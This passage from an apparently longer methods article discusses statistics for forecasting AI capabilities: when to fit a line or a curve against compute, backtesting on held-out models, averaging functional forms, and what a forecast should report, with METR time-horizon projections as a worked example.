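If the forecast includes other predictors, the forecaster should repeat the predictor selection with a smooth curve for compute and see which predictors remain. The STRATOS review gives a medical example in which replacing a line with a curve changed the conclusion. A model with a linear effect of body mass index showed no evidence of an association with death from coronary heart disease. A model with a smooth curve and the same other variables showed higher mortality among both very lean and obese people.

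A predictor that drops out of the fit when compute is allowed a smooth, nonlinear effect may have been standing in for curvature. It may also have a real effect that is now harder to detect, because less of its variation is independent of compute. The forecaster should therefore compare its coefficient and standard error in the two fits. If the coefficient falls towards zero and the standard error stays similar, this suggests the predictor was standing in for curvature. A similar coefficient with a much larger standard error suggests the new fit has less power to detect the predictor's effect. With data on only a dozen AI models, a squared term is more realistic than a spline, and the forecaster should consider only a few other predictors.

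### Holding out the largest or latest models

A backtest measures accuracy beyond the data used for fitting, which is what the forecaster cares about most. *From Approximation to Emergence* argues that a scaling law is useful if it predicts held-out runs at the scale where people will make decisions. Frontier forecasters have no runs at that scale, so they can only test shorter extrapolations. Published comparisons of formulas have the same limitation.

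Suppose the forecaster in the example fits a line to the nine smallest of the 12 models and predicts the other three. Curvature makes these predictions 2.0 points too high on average, but the average miss also has a random error of about 3.1 points. This backtest would therefore probably look fine, even though the line fitted to all 12 models will be about 7 points too high two steps ahead. Repeating training runs with different random seeds, as Zhao and Ren suggest for small pilot runs, reduces the part of the random error that comes from training.

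### Should the forecaster keep the line?

If none of the checks detects curvature, there are still good reasons to use the line. The next table compares typical (root-mean-square) errors two steps ahead when the true curve is the example's parabola. The last column averages the two forecasts with equal weight.

| Models | Line | Quadratic | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.8 points | 9.4 points | 6.4 points |
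| 20 | 7.6 points | 7.8 points | 5.7 points |
| 40 | 7.5 points | 5.8 points | 4.9 points |

With 12 models, the line does better than the quadratic even though the quadratic has the correct form, because estimating the curvature q adds random error that outweighs the bias it removes. The quadratic does better once the true curvature exceeds the standard error of q, which happens here at a little over 20 models.

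A line also gives the forecaster fewer ways to reach a preferred answer. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compares linear, quadratic, power-law and saturating growth of ability over time. The four shapes fit the data about equally well but give very different forecasts. The table shows the mean dates for two time-horizon milestones, with 95% intervals.

| Shape | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
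|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power-law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never reached | Almost never reached |

Someone who wanted an earlier date for the 125-year horizon could move it up by 31 months by choosing the quadratic over the line, and no test of fit would provide strong evidence against that choice. METR says it uses two-parameter fits because they are easy to understand and because it has too few tasks to estimate more parameters.

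The same table also gives the best reason not to report only the line. The line's interval for the 125-year horizon starts in June 2031, 18 months after the quadratic's mean date, so reporting the line alone would make the forecast look much more certain than it is. A reasonable compromise is to keep the line as the main forecast, choose a few alternatives before seeing their forecasts, and report them all.

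### Averaging and ranges

In the example, averaging the line and the quadratic is more accurate than using either alone at every sample size in the table, because it halves the line's bias without taking on all of the quadratic's random error. But if the relation were exactly straight, the average's typical error with 12 models would be 5.3 points, compared with 2.9 for the line.

To calculate the uncertainty of an average, let form k have weight wₖ, forecast fₖ and forecast variance sₖ², and let f̄ be the weighted average of the forecasts. The combined variance is

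Σ wₖ·[sₖ² + (fₖ − f̄)²]

The second term adds the disagreement between the forms, which each form's own interval omits. The forecaster has to choose the weights partly by judgment, because data that can't distinguish between the forms can't determine the weights either.

Averaging the dates from different models can be misleading. Giving the linear and quadratic models equal weight puts the 125-year horizon in March 2031, earlier than the linear model's entire 95% interval. The average also has to leave out the saturating model, which usually gives no date. It is better to average the probabilities each model gives for reaching the milestone by a given year, or to report the full range.

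Even a single functional form can give a range of forecasts. Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend calculating the highest and lowest predictions among all near-optimal fits instead of reporting whichever fit the software returns. Searching from more starting points doesn't always produce a better fit. On the Llama 3 data, a search from 32 starting points found a better fit than one from 3,125.

Averaging the forecasts from several functional forms, or reporting their range, does not correct an error that all the forms share. If every forecast is 10 points too high, the average is too, and their range may still be narrow. The four time-horizon shapes all use release date as their only input, so none of them would account for a slowdown in compute growth. They also treat the estimated human completion times as exact, which makes all the intervals too narrow, a limitation noted in the reanalysis.

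### What statisticians have not settled

The 2020 STRATOS review found too little evidence to recommend any one method for choosing variables and the shapes of their effects. It lists seven areas that need more research. The most relevant to AI forecasting are how spline methods compare, how to select variables and shapes together, and how to calculate valid intervals after selection.

The methods differ in how readily they replace a straight line with a curve. Fractional polynomials, a widely used approach, choose from a small set of powers and logarithms and keep the straight line unless a test strongly favours a curve. Splines with a smoothing penalty instead use the data to set how much the curve bends. The review says that analysts often assume linearity without considering whether it is plausible, but also that choosing a form from the data biases the estimates.

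Fixing every detail in advance would avoid that bias, but the review considers this almost always unrealistic in observational studies and warns that it could mean ignoring a model that fits much better. When analysts use the data to choose a model, standard software still calculates intervals as if they had chosen it in advance, which the statistician Leo Breiman called a "quiet scandal". The review suggests, among other things, averaging a few statistical models chosen beforehand and repeating the whole selection procedure on resampled data. With data on 12 models, resampling can show that a selection is unstable, but it can't reveal a bend beyond the range of the data.

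### What a forecast should report

*(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law research, includes a checklist that asks for the formula, its variables and fitted parameters, the reason for choosing it and what it assumes about how the variables interact. For a capability forecast, the most useful details are:

- **Scale of the response:** whether the forecaster fitted raw scores, log-odds, an index or a logged time horizon, along with any assumed floor or ceiling.
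- **Range of inputs:** the smallest and largest compute or the earliest and latest date, the number of models, and how far the forecast extends beyond them.
- **Forms tried:** every form the forecaster fitted, including rejected ones, with its forecast, its backtest error and the smallest curvature the data could have detected.
- **Predictors that survive:** which predictors keep a similar coefficient under every form, and which depend on a straight-line effect of compute.
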